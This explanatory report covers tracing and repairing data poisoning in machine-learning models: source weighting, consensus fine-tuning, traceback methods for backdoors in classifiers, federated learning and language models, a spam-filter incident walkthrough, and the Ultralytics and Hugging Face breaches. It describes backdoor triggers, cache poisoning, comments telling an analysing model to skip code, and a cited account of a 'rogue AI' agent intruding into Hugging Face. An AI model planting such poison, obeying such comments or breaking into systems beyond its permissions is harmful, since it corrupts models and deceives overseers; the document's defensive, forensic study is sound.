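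The segment test can use measures other than accuracy. For example, a company could count how often each model delivers known scams or writes insecure code. But it would have to guess the harm in advance and, for a backdoor, the trigger as well. Once somebody has reported a bad output, the company has a specific failure to test and can try to trace it to the training data.

Esfandiari and colleagues propose a statistical test for whether a source that was once clean has since been poisoned with a trigger. The test uses the data itself instead of the model's accuracy. They prove that it does better than guessing, and in their experiments its error rates were close to those of the best existing methods. A company would need data from before the attack for comparison, which is another reason to keep old snapshots and record when each example arrived.

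### Weighting sources or requiring them to agree

A company doesn't have to choose between keeping a source and dropping it. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, give each source a weight according to how closely its data resembles a small trusted set. The weights add up to 1, and the method chooses them to make this total as small as possible:

```
sum of (weight × distance from the trusted set)
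  + λ × square root of [ sum of (weight² / number of examples) ]
```

The distance is the largest gap in average error that any model of the chosen type could have between the source and the trusted set. The first line favours sources that resemble the trusted data, and the second favours using as many examples as possible. The company sets the balance between the two with λ. When λ is very high, each source gets weight in proportion to its size. When λ is close to zero, almost all the weight goes to the source nearest the trusted set.

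This reduces the influence of a source whose data is bad throughout, but it has little effect on a few poisoned examples in a good source. If each error is between 0 and 1 and 0.1% of a source is poisoned, the poisoned examples can change the distance by at most 0.001.

More recent methods also use what the company knows about its contributors. *ANML* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026) combines each example's effect on the model with the contributor's track record and whether anyone has verified the data. In one experiment, 40% of the contributors gave wrong labels. As the errors became subtler, the improvement from judging examples individually fell from about 58% to 17%, while the improvement from judging each contributor's work as a whole stayed between 74% and 88%.

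That supports the idea behind the segment test, but the evidence is weak. The paper says the subtle errors included swapping cats and dogs, but also says the dataset was handwritten digits. The contributors' records were simulated, the largest of the five datasets had about 32,600 examples, and the researchers did not test backdoors.

Faked credentials also made the method less accurate than ignoring sources. On a small wine dataset, the recommended version had an error rate of 20.5% when attackers faked good records, against 9.3% for a method that ignored sources. Zahn and colleagues have another version that ignores the records when they conflict with the examples' effect on the model, and its error rate was also 9.3%. That avoids the extra errors, but the company then gains nothing from its source records. Attackers can also get good or neutral records without faking them. *Trust and Reputation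 in Data Sharing* (2025) describes participants who behave honestly for most of the time before attacking, and others who abandon an account with a bad reputation and start again with a neutral one.

A different approach is to learn only what several sources agree on. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a separate copy of a language model on each source's data. The copies then jointly write new answers to the training prompts, one token at a time. In the simplest version, each possible next token gets the lowest probability that any copy gives it, and the method rescales the results to add up to 1. Finally, the researchers train a fresh model on these answers.

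Suppose a company uses models from three suppliers to recommend a product, and one model gives the brand name "Acme" a 40% chance while the other two each give it 1%. Averaging the three values would give Acme 14%, while taking the lowest would give it 1% before rescaling. The company can take the lowest value without knowing in advance that the first supplier was promoting Acme.

In one test, two sources both taught the model to end its answers with a joke, and each also taught it a different unwanted opening word. The final model ended 94% of 320 answers with a joke and never used either opening word. In another test, the sources contained number sequences that carried a hidden preference for an animal, which no filter could have found in the text. The final model mostly kept the joke and showed almost none of the preference. None of the three main experiments used a backdoor with a trigger.

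Requiring every source to agree can also remove useful behaviour. When the researchers took the jokes out of one of four sources, the joint answers contained no jokes. Requiring only three of the four to agree restored the joke in 104 of 128 answers. But in another experiment, where some sources contained bad medical advice, the looser rule allowed more bad advice into the answers. With one bad source out of four, 1 of 80 answers to medical questions was bad, compared with 13 with two bad sources and 36 with three.

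The method needs a separate model for each source, so it suits a company with a few suppliers better than one with 10,000 accounts. It also relies on the useful behaviour having more support among the sources than any harmful behaviour. Narang and colleagues did not test sources that adapt their data to the rule, and they acknowledge that one actor posing as several sources could create the agreement the method requires. A company using the method should find out who owns its suppliers, and where they get their data, before counting them as separate sources.

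## Tracing a bad output back to training data

When a user reports a bad output, the company running the model can try to trace it to its cause. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) defines this task, the poison traceback problem, as finding the training examples responsible for one misclassification caused by an attack.

If the spam filter delivers a scam message, the lineage graph leads from model 13 to snapshot 7, but the snapshot holds two million examples. Traceback may narrow these to a few hundred, and the source records then connect them to a supplier, an account or a step in the pipeline. Suppose the traced examples all came in one supplier's file. If they still match the hashes that the company recorded when the file arrived, the poison was already in it. If they don't, somebody changed them later, and the investigator should find out who could write to the data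 before training. Shan and colleagues point out that filtering can't prevent such tampering if the breach happens after the company has filtered the data.

Traceback doesn't help when the training data contains no bad examples, as when somebody has edited a model's weights directly. The company can check for this first by retraining on the same data snapshot with trusted code.

### Why single examples are hard to isolate

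A training program adjusts the weights in many small steps. For each example in a batch it calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how the model's error on that example would change if the weight rose slightly. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the average error:

```
new weights = old weights - learning rate × average gradient
```

During training, almost every example affects almost every weight, and each step starts from weights shaped by all the earlier examples. Tracing a model's output therefore leads back to the whole training set, a problem security researchers call dependency explosion. After an ordinary computer break-in, by contrast, an investigator can often trace a stolen file back to one email attachment.

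Poisoned examples also act as a group. An attack needs some minimum number of them, so if the attacker supplies more than that, removing any single one changes almost nothing. Testing every possible group is infeasible, because there are about 5 × 10⁷⁹ ways to choose 20 examples from 80,000.

Influence functions are the standard way to estimate the effect of one training example without retraining the model. The score is, in outline:

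```
influence = (gradient for the bad output)
            · H⁻¹ · (gradient for the training example)
```

A positive score means that training on the example made the bad output more likely. Each entry in H records how changing one weight alters the gradient for another weight or for itself, so a model with a million weights has a trillion entries in H. Programs avoid writing out all of H, but the calculation is still slow and often inaccurate for deep neural networks. Shan and colleagues tried it on a BadNets backdoor in a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images, and precision and recall were both below 69%. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

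### Eliminating the innocent data

Shan and colleagues instead search for groups, and they look for innocent groups first. Their method needs the model, all of its training data and the exact input that went wrong. It works like this:

1. For each training example, calculate how the model's last layer would change if the model had to forget the example. "Forgetting" here means giving every possible class the same probability.
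2. Sort the examples into two clusters, so that those with similar effects on the weights end up together.
3. For each cluster, fine-tune a copy of the model to forget that cluster while keeping its answers on the rest of the training data.
4. Give each copy the input that went wrong. If a copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model, set aside the cluster it forgot as innocent.
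5. Split the remaining examples into two new clusters and repeat. When neither cluster passes the test, the examples that remain are the suspected poison.

The fourth step works because forgetting innocent data leaves the poison with a larger share of what the model has learned. In the CIFAR-10 test, the original model's average loss corresponds to about 91% confidence in the wrong answer. Confidence rose to about 98% after the model forgot an innocent cluster, and fell to about 0.1% after it forgot a poisoned one. Extra poisoned examples don't defeat the test, because they tend to fall in the same cluster as the others. The gap is so wide that the investigator only needs to see whether confidence rises or falls, so the forgetting can be much less thorough than it would need to be to repair the model.

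This table lists the six attacks tested. The first three use false labels, and the last three keep the correct ones. Where there are two figures, the first is for CIFAR-10 and the second for ImageNet.

| Attack | Method | Precision | Recall | Minutes on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Adds a patch as the trigger | 99.5% / 99.1% | 98.9% / 99.1% | 11 / 143 |
| Trojan | Computes a stronger trigger, for face recognition | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
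| Physical backdoor | Uses real eyeglasses as the trigger | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Alters images to resemble one target image inside the model | 98.4% / 99.3% | 96.8% / 97.4% | 19 / 202 |
| Witches' Brew | Alters images to affect the weights as a mislabelled target would | 99.7% / 99.1% | 96.8% / 97.9% | 21 / 194 |
| Malware backdoor | Uses a set of file features as the trigger | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

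The paper's headline figures of 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall are the lowest in the table. Each result is an average over 1,000 misclassified inputs. The poisoned examples that the method missed seem to have contributed little to the attack. In the eyeglasses test, removing them lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08% on average, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples lowered it by 1.02%.

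The first round also helps distinguish poisoning from evasion. If the investigator cannot set aside either cluster, the error probably has a cause other than poisoning. Shan and colleagues tested this on four evasion attacks and on ordinary mistakes, across five datasets, and the method never wrongly diagnosed poisoning.

Attackers who knew about the method could weaken it only slightly, and their own attacks suffered more. In one test, the attacker added 10,000 images designed to fill the gap between clean and poisoned data. Precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 21%. (The paper's summary puts the largest loss at under 4%, which doesn't fit this result.)

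These are impressive numbers, but the backdoor tests on images poisoned a large share of the training data (10%). Later researchers had much less success with the method on other kinds of model.

### Finding a client in federated learning

In federated learning the server never sees the training data, so the most it can do is find the client that sent harmful updates. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, describe a method called FLForensics, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. During training, the server regularly saves the shared model and each client's update, by default every tenth round. After a bad output, it scores each client:

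```
score = sum over saved rounds of
        learning rate × (direction that makes the bad output
        more likely) · (client's update)
```

A client gets a high score if its updates repeatedly pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which is the direction of the negative gradient for the bad output. This method resembles an influence function without the Hessian, so it takes much less computation.

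On its own, the score also implicates honest clients. Suppose an attacker has taught a shared model to call any photo with a certain patch a bird. A client with thousands of genuine bird photos has also pushed the model towards answering "bird". Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a second score in the same way, using an image of random noise labelled "bird". The birdwatcher's updates make "bird" more likely for almost any image, whereas the attacker's mostly affect images with the patch. With invented scores, it might look like this:

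| Clients | Score on the bad output | Score on the noise | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 attackers | 8 each | 1 each | 0.13 |
| 10 honest birdwatchers | 5 each | 6 each | 1.2 |
| 70 other honest clients | -1 each | -1 each | Already cleared |

The method clusters the clients by their two scores and clears any cluster whose average first score isn't positive. It then calculates the ratio for all the remaining clients together, here 80 divided by 210, or 0.38. It flags a cluster as malicious if the cluster's own ratio is at or below that value, so it flags the attackers and clears the birdwatchers.

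Jia and colleagues tested three attacks on five datasets, usually with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. FLForensics wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the honest clients and missed at most 12.5% of the malicious ones. Using only the first score, it wrongly flagged 10% to 16% of honest clients in 13 of the 15 tests. An adapted version of *Poison Forensics* often wrongly flagged honest clients too, even though it was given access to the clients' private data.

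The final rule can flag clients even when there was no attack. Its threshold is an average over the suspicious clusters, so at least one of them is always at or below it, and the rule flags at least one client whenever any cluster has a positive first score. In one experiment, the trigger was so small that the attack had almost no effect, and FLForensics missed all 20 malicious clients and flagged ten honest ones. The server therefore has to establish first that the error came from poisoning. Jia and colleagues offer a test for this, which correctly classified 96% of 50 poisoned inputs and 98% of 50 ordinary errors.

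An attacker can also make tracing harder by attacking less often. When malicious clients attacked in each round with a probability of 20%, FLForensics missed 35% of them, and the backdoor worked 20% of the time. Jia and colleagues consider such attacks ineffective, but that success rate could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

Storage limits how far the method can scale. The saved updates for the small models in the experiments took up between 3 and 22 GB. For CIFAR-10, each of the 15,000 updates was about 1 MB. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, the same number of updates would fill 210 TB. The server could save fewer rounds, since accuracy was still 97% with ten checkpoints instead of 150. Stored updates are also a privacy risk if somebody later breaks into the server.

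### Tracing language models through their representations

A language model has billions of weights, so the effect of one training example is spread thinly across them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds that short answers tend to produce larger gradients than long ones, so a method that compares gradients directly may rank examples by length.

The RepT method uses the model's representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. It picks one layer and makes a signature for every training example from two pieces. The first is the representation of the prompt's last token, which summarises the request. The second is the gradient for the answer's first token, which gives the direction in which the representation would have to change to produce that answer. RepT makes a signature for the bad output in the same way and ranks the training examples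 by their similarity to it.

Li and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned them on about 5,000 examples, 250 of which either were harmful answers or contained a backdoor trigger. At least 98% of RepT's top 100 examples were bad. For the backdoor, influence functions scored 3% to 5%, no better than picking examples at random, since 5% of the data was poisoned. In a third test, 100 of 1,000 examples contained a planted factual error, and 88% to 98% of the top 100 were correct matches.

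RepT can also identify particular words in training examples. After one model learned that the chemical symbol for silver was Na, RepT highlighted "Na" in the training examples responsible. An investigator could then correct the error and keep the rest of each example.

The method also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, where influence functions ran out of memory. It took about five hours, and 98.5% of its top 100 results were correct. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it took 22 minutes, compared with 20 hours for influence functions. Each example's signature takes up 14 KB for the smaller model, so a million examples would need only 14 GB.

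The small size of these tests is a bigger gap in the evidence, since none used more than about 5,000 examples. RepT also produces a ranking with no cut-off. The researchers knew there were 250 bad examples, but an investigator wouldn't know whether to stop at 50 or 5,000. A high rank also means only that the model processes two examples similarly, which doesn't show that one caused the other.

### Tracing insecure code without gradients

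Companies often don't keep gradients from training, so Gao, Quan and colleagues (*Beware What You Autocomplete*, 2026) designed CodeTracer, a method that needs only the fine-tuning data and a report of the bad output. It is for code-completion assistants, where a backdoor might make the model suggest code with a known security flaw.

First, a separate language model writes a description of the flaw, including the ways an attacker might disguise it. A search program then divides every training file into functions and finds the 500 files containing the functions most similar to the bad code. Finally, the language model compares each of these files with the description and decides whether the file contains the same unsafe behaviour.

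In the main tests, the training set had 80,000 clean files and usually 20 poisoned ones. Across eight attacks and three kinds of flaw, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. It took 47 seconds and cost $0.33 per bad output. With 8 million clean files, it still missed at most 2%. The method from *Poison Forensics* missed between 17% and 89% in the main tests. Gao and colleagues explain that backdoored code looks too much like ordinary code to form its own cluster. The poisoned files may also have been harder to find because they made up only 0.025% of the training set.

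CodeTracer missed 5% of the files when attackers tried to evade it by padding the malicious functions with irrelevant code, and 2% when they added comments instructing the language model not to analyse those functions. The padding had little effect because the search scores each function separately and uses the best match in the file.

CodeTracer's weakness is that it also flags clean files, between 25 and 72 of them in each test. That is less than 0.1% of the clean files, but most tests had only 20 poisoned files to find, so only about 22 to 44% of the flagged files were poisoned. Some of the clean files it flagged probably contained the same flaw because a programmer had made an ordinary mistake. Removing those files from the training set would do little harm, but accusing the programmers who wrote them of an attack would be wrong.

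### When the cause doesn't resemble the harm

CodeTracer searches for training data that contains the bad behaviour, so it can't be expected to work when the data that caused the behaviour looks completely different from it. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code begins giving harmful answers in conversations unrelated to programming.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, used gradients to look for a connection between insecure code examples and the harmful answers that fine-tuned models had given. They reduced the computation by using only the last four blocks of the model and compressing the result to 64 numbers per layer. They then compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of the harmful answers. In a randomly chosen pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure example's gradient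 was more similar to those of the harmful answers 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, where guessing would give 50%. The signal is real, but for the Qwen model it is far too weak to justify accusing the author of any one example.

The method's speed is more impressive. It processed 939,343 examples from Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight GPUs, using a small, 0.6-billion-parameter model. Removing the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers made three models trained on the rest more resistant to an automated attack on their safety training. The attack's success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Removing 20% with an ordinary content filter lowered Qwen's rate only to 47.3%.

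Reddy and colleagues suggest that the method could also serve as a forensic tool, but they tested it only as a filter before training. Discarding about 188,000 suspect examples can be acceptable when filtering, but a list that long would do little to help an investigator trace a bad output.

The five methods need different things from a company, so it has to choose what to keep before it knows which it will need:

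| Method | What the company must have | Largest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | Model, all training data, the bad input | 2.6 million images | A set of examples |
| Jia and colleagues | Shared models and clients' updates saved during training, the bad input | 100 clients | A set of clients |
| Li and colleagues | Model, all fine-tuning data, the bad output | 70 billion parameters, about 5,000 examples | A ranking |
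| Gao and colleagues | All fine-tuning data, the bad output | 8 million files | A set of files |
| Reddy and colleagues | A model for computing gradients, all fine-tuning data, a set of bad outputs | 939,343 examples | A ranking |

None of these experiments traced an output to the pretraining data of a large language model. False alarms may be a bigger obstacle to doing so than computing time. At the speed that Reddy and colleagues report, processing the 155 million documents in the earlier pretraining example would take about a week, if they were as long as those in Tulu 3. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, about the same as CodeTracer's, some 77,500 of those documents would be wrongly flagged.

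### From traced examples to a responsible source

Source records can make such a list useful, because false alarms should be spread over many sources while poison tends to share one. But counting flagged examples isn't enough, since a large supplier will have some by chance. The investigator should compare each source's count with its share of the data. Suppose a trace flags 60 examples:

| Source | Share of the data | Flagged examples expected by chance | Flagged examples found |
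|---|---|---|---|
| Large supplier | 50% | 30 | 24 |
| Other accounts | 49.5% | 29.7 | 18 |
| One contractor | 0.5% | 0.3 | 18 |

The supplier has the most flagged examples but fewer than expected, while the contractor has 60 times the expected number. This is a good reason to look at the contractor's work, though there may be an innocent explanation. If the bad output was a flaw in a web template and the contractor wrote most of the template code, it would be normal for the contractor to have this many flagged examples. The contractor would be in the same position as the birdwatchers in federated learning. It would be fairer to compare the contractor with other people who wrote the same kind of code.

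The next step is to test whether the contractor's examples caused the bad output. The company can train a model without them and see whether the output disappears, then train another that instead leaves out an equal number of similar examples from other people. When Gao and colleagues removed the files that CodeTracer had flagged, the attacks' success rates fell from 17–89% to 3% or less. This shows that the flagged files included the cause, but not that every flagged file contributed, because the researchers removed clean files along with the poisoned ones.

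Even a clear result in this test is evidence about the data, and only weak evidence about anyone's intentions. The contractor may have planted the examples, but somebody could also have stolen the contractor's account or changed the files after delivery. The contractor may also have copied code from a public repository without knowing that it was malicious. Gao and colleagues consider an attacker who publishes poisoned code and artificially raises its popularity, so innocent programmers could easily pass it on. There may also be no attacker. Reddy and colleagues note that nobody designed the harmful examples they found in Tulu 3 as an attack, although the effect resembled poisoning.

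Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere. A meaningless trigger phrase that appears in the work of several supposedly unrelated accounts is hard to explain as a mistake. Login records might show that one person controlled all the accounts, and earlier versions of the files might show when the phrase first appeared. This evidence depends on records that nobody has altered, and Shan and colleagues describe reliable provenance for training data as an open problem.

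Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could also craft an input that leads the traceback method to blame an innocent supplier, which they call a "false flag" attack. They expect this to be difficult because the attacker would need access to the training data. It may be easier with CodeTracer, which starts from a user's report, because a dishonest user could invent a bad output that resembles a competitor's code. Gao and colleagues assume that users report honestly and recommend a human check. The company should at least confirm that the saved version of the model produces the reported output.

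Shan and colleagues want a person to confirm the result before any lasting decision. The amount of confirmation needed should depend on what the company plans to do. It can reasonably stop using a contractor's examples for a week based on a trace alone, because that does little harm and is easy to reverse. Before it ends the contract or names anyone publicly, it should have the results of the removal test, records that rule out a change after delivery, and the contractor's own explanation. The contractor may know nothing about the examples, which could be the first sign of a stolen account.

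## Containing the attack and repairing the model

A removal test can take days, and the affected model keeps making the same mistakes in the meantime. A company therefore has to limit the damage before it knows exactly what happened.

Suppose that in week 16 users of the spam filter start complaining about advertisements for a fake pill. The company trains a new model every week on about 2 million messages, and a trace points to the forty accounts that filed 30,000 false "not spam" reports in weeks 12 to 15. The response has nine steps, each of which depends on particular records:

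| Step | Record that decides it |
|---|---|
| Preserve logs and artifacts | Deletion schedules, which give the logs that will disappear first |
| Tell drift, skewing and injection apart | Hashes of the model files; sources of the new training data |
| Stop retraining | List of training jobs that read the suspect source |
| Find every affected model | Lineage graph, followed forwards |
| Roll back | Arrival time of the first suspect example; dates and hashes of older models |
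| Close the entry point | Access logs and attestations |
| Repair the model | Identifiers and sources of the suspect examples |
| Retest | Saved bad outputs |
| Notify users | Deployment dates |

The order of the response steps can change. Pausing the training jobs takes minutes and is easy to undo, so it needn't wait for a diagnosis. If malware has stolen users' passwords, the company should tell those users at once.

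### From the first complaint to the rollback

The company first switches off automatic deletion. If report logs expire after 90 days, those from week 12 will be deleted in about two months. The company then copies the report logs, the training snapshots and models 12 to 15 to storage that the suspects can't write to, and records the hashes of the copies. Staff should block the forty accounts without deleting them, because deletion could also destroy their login history.

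Staff next make a rough diagnosis, because retraining on the latest data, the usual remedy for drift, would train the filter on more of the attacker's reports. If the hash of the model in service differs from the one the training program recorded, somebody has replaced or altered the file. If the hashes match, staff can check where the new training data came from. In this case nearly all of the change comes from forty accounts in the feedback records, which suggests skewing rather than drift. If it had come from one supplier's file, data injection would be more likely. A matching hash doesn't rule out malicious training code, so the company may still need to retrain on the same snapshot with trusted code.

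The company then pauses every training job that reads user reports, including jobs for other products, so that model 16 doesn't learn from the same accounts. At a company that can retrain every five hours, as Cursor can, a day's delay could add four or five affected models. The filter will slowly go out of date during the pause, though the company can keep training it on reports from a small group of vetted users.

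To find the affected models, an investigator starts from the forty accounts, looks up their 30,000 reports, and traces these through the snapshots and training runs to models 12 to 15. An engineer also fine-tuned a version of model 14 as a filter for a business customer, using only that customer's mail. A search for the false reports would miss this filter because they aren't in its own training data. Only its link to model 14 in the lineage graph shows that it may have inherited the fault.

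Model 11 is the obvious one to restore, since the company finished training it before the first false report arrived. Staff should check this against the accounts' whole history, because a few trial reports in week 9 would make model 11 suspect too. They also need to restore the tokenizer, configuration and blocking threshold that went with model 11, and compare every file with the hashes from the same week. The business customer needs a version descended from model 11 or an earlier model. If none exists, the company can run that customer's mail through model 11 itself.

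If the company rolls back to model 11, which was not trained on data from weeks 12 to 15, the filter will miss some new scams and block some legitimate mail that model 15 would deliver. Staff can run both models on last week's stored mail to see how much worse model 11 performs. If the difference is large, the company could keep model 15 and add a temporary rule that blocks the pill advertisements. This would be risky if model 15 contained a backdoor, because staff may not know which inputs contain the trigger.

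### Ultralytics and the leftover token

Restoring an old model doesn't stop the attacker from trying again, so the company also has to close every route the attacker could still use. The Ultralytics project closed only some of those routes in December 2024.

Ultralytics makes a computer-vision package for Python, which had 61 million downloads according to HiddenLayer. Other projects, such as ComfyUI-Impact-Pack and MinerU, depend on it. Within three days an attacker published four versions on PyPI that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, gives the times of the first two from PyPI's internal logs, and the security company Snyk gives those of the others:

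| Version | Published (UTC) | Removed (UTC) | Time available | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | December 4, 20:51 | December 5, 09:15 | 12 h 24 min | The project's build workflow |
| 8.3.42 | December 5, 12:47 | December 5, 13:47 | 1 h | The project's build workflow |
| 8.3.45 | December 7, 01:41 | December 7, 10:08 | 8 h 27 min | A leftover token |
| 8.3.46 | December 7, 02:27 | December 7, 10:09 | 7 h 42 min | A leftover token |

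One user noticed the attack because the code on PyPI didn't match the code on GitHub, and another because a processor was running at 100% after the update. The automatic abuse detection at Google Colab, an online programming service, also flagged suspicious activity.

PyPI had begun supporting attestations only weeks before. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* explains that each one ties the name and hash of a package file to the repository and workflow that published it. Investigators could see from the attestations and Sigstore's transparency log that the project's own workflow had published versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*, this considerably narrowed the search. Nobody had used a stolen token to upload these versions, so the malicious code had to be in the source repository or have entered during the build.

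The malicious code entered during the build. GitHub Actions, the service that built the package, keeps a cache of files from earlier runs to save time. The attacker used an insecure workflow to plant malicious files in that cache, and the release workflow then included them in the package. The source code on GitHub stayed clean. Removing version 8.3.41 from PyPI did not clear the cache, and three and a half hours later the same workflow published version 8.3.42.

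The project then stopped its automatic releases. About 36 hours later, versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 appeared, this time with no attestations and no matching activity in the repository. Investigators could tell from these gaps that the attacker had changed methods. The attacker was now using an API token, a long-lived password for uploading packages, which the build workflow could still read. PyPI thinks the project may have kept the token from before it moved to short-lived credentials.

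The project could have prevented the second round by revoking that token. Adnan Khan, the researcher who identified the cache as the route, said that Ultralytics should assume the attacker had every secret and replace them all, and that he was shocked it hadn't done so immediately. PyPI advises any compromised project to do the same, delete the bad releases and keep investigators informed. At least one malicious version was available for about 22 hours in total, including eight and a half hours because the token still worked.

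Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, wrote in a security advisory that the attack appeared to be sophisticated and had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". William Woodruff of Trail of Bits disagreed, replying that the workflow had produced valid attestations and that PyPI had verified them. The attestations had also given investigators a signed timestamp and an exact source reference that supported the cache theory. Woodruff did not think the attack was sophisticated either, because the attacker used a ready-made script for a known weakness. The component that let the attacker in had had a flaw of the same type earlier that year.

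Woodruff's company helped build the attestation system, so he had a stake in defending it, but the public records support him on the first two releases. "Bypassed" fits the later two slightly better, because PyPI accepted them without attestations, although its rules made attestations optional. Jocher's complaint also reflects a real limit, since a user who checked version 8.3.41 would have found valid provenance for a malicious package and, as Khan notes, could not have inspected the build's cache.

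The usual package installers didn't check attestations in 2024. Trail of Bits suggested that installers should record who attested to a package and stop if that identity changes or the attestations disappear. This rule could have blocked versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 for anyone whose previous version had an attestation, but it would still have accepted 8.3.41 and 8.3.42.

The attestations were more useful to investigators than to users. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, for Google's open-source security team, that responders could audit the attack while it was happening and afterwards. Most projects could not have offered this, because only about 9% of the 360 most popular packages had attestations for their latest release at the time. PyPI can also act faster now, because warnings from trusted reporters can trigger an automatic quarantine, as they did for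 the telnyx package (PyPI, 2026).

Woodruff called the project very lucky that the attacker had only added a cryptocurrency miner. Code inside a training job can usually read the job's credentials and write to its checkpoints. Besides uninstalling the package, a company that trained models on an affected computer should therefore use its build records to find every run that loaded one of the four versions, replace the credentials those runs could read, and check their output files.

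### Checking what else the attacker changed

Hugging Face faced this problem on a much larger scale after its July 2026 breach, which began with a malicious dataset. Its users needed to know whether the models and datasets on the site were still the ones their publishers had uploaded.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps that users host on the site). It also said the company had verified that its own software packages and container images (ready-made copies of programs) were clean, but didn't explain how.

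The company published a longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account of that report by the IT company noze, describes some of the checks for tampering. The published images and packages matched their expected hashes. The intruder had gained write access to source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes there. Both noze's account and Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring* report the conclusion that customers' models and datasets were unaffected, but neither describes how this was checked.

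If the intruder couldn't change the stored hash, a matching hash is stronger evidence that the model is unaltered than a search that finds no signs of tampering, because the intruder may have left few signs. The intrusion lasted from July 9 to 13, so a company that had recorded a model's hash before July 9 could download the same version again and compare its hash with the recorded one. A company with no such record would need a signature from the publisher.

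### Retraining without the suspect data

Once the entry point is closed, the company needs a replacement for the old model. It can retrain without the suspect data or try to unlearn that data, and both have weaknesses that rollback doesn't:

| Repair | What the company needs | What it loses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A saved model from before the attack | Everything the model has learned since | The attack began earlier than anyone thought |
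| Retraining | The data, the code and a list of suspect examples | Computing time and some honest data | Poison that nobody found affects the new model too |
| Unlearning | The model and, usually, a list of poisoned examples | Some accuracy | The harmful behaviour survives |

Retraining from scratch completely removes the influence of the examples the company leaves out, but Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that unidentified poison in the remaining data puts the backdoor back into the new model. Suppose an attacker planted 2,500 documents and the company finds 80% of them. The remaining 500 are twice the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so the company could pay for a complete training run and get the same backdoor again.

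Source records reduce this risk because they let the company remove everything that came from a suspect account or supplier, including examples that the trace didn't flag. The company will lose some honest data, but all the reports from the spammer's forty accounts make up only 1.5% of the filter's training set. If the spammer also used accounts that nobody has connected to the forty, the reports from those accounts will stay in the training set.

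If the company recorded the order in which the run read its examples, it may be able to return to the last checkpoint before the first poisoned one and continue from there with cleaned data. A checkpoint 40,000 steps into a run of 100,000 would save 40% of the computing. The saving is much smaller if the poison is scattered at random, because the first of 250 poisoned documents would appear, on average, only 0.4% of the way through the run.

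### What unlearning leaves behind

For a large model, retraining may be too expensive to do after every incident. Unlearning tries to get a similar result with a short burst of extra training. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the normal training step, so that the model gets worse at the poisoned examples:

```
new weights = old weights + rate × gradient for the poisoned examples
```

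Too much of this ruins the model. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which studies models that summarise text, therefore uses a tenth of the learning rate for fine-tuning and allows at most 50 steps. After every ten steps, the program tests the model on 500 clean examples and returns to the previous checkpoint if its score has fallen below 95% of the original. For about 1,000 poisoned examples, the paper gives a time of 30 to 40 minutes on one GPU. The score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, fell by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. This check protects the quality of ordinary summaries, but a company would need a separate test to find out whether the poison still worked.

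Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested whether eight unlearning methods could remove the effects of poisoned data. They gave each method the complete list of poisoned examples, which is more than most investigators will have. Some attacks lowered an image classifier's overall accuracy, and others made it misclassify one chosen image. Another used a trigger word, such as "Disney", to change a language model's judgement of whether a text was positive or negative.

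They also designed a harmless form of poison to measure what unlearning leaves behind. They added random noise, too faint to see, to some of the training images and kept a copy of it. After unlearning, they calculated a score for each of these images:

```
score = (gradient for the original image · the added noise)
        / (strength of the noise × length of the gradient)
```

The gradient measures how the model's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a model that has never trained on the noise, the scores average about 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Training on the noise raises the average, and perfect unlearning would bring it back to 0. With 400 images, an average of 0.3 would be six standard errors above zero, so even a weak trace is easy to detect. The test needs only one training run, whereas some earlier unlearning audits needed hundreds.

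None of the eight methods undid all of the attacks, even with a fairly large computing budget. How well a method worked depended on the kind of poison and the model's task. Pawelczyk and colleagues saw some signs of promise but concluded that the methods "currently provide limited benefit over retraining".

*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the word "unlearning", offers part of an explanation. Attackers design poisoned examples to cause a behaviour, such as a response to a trigger, rather than to be memorised. A model can therefore stop reproducing the examples and still behave as the attacker wanted.

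Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on an image classifier after an attacker had flipped 2,500 or 5,000 labels. Some methods repaired the damage reasonably well, but one kept the model accurate only when 2,500 labels were flipped, not 5,000. Results also differed between flipped labels and backdoors, so a company can't assume that a method that worked after one incident will work after the next.

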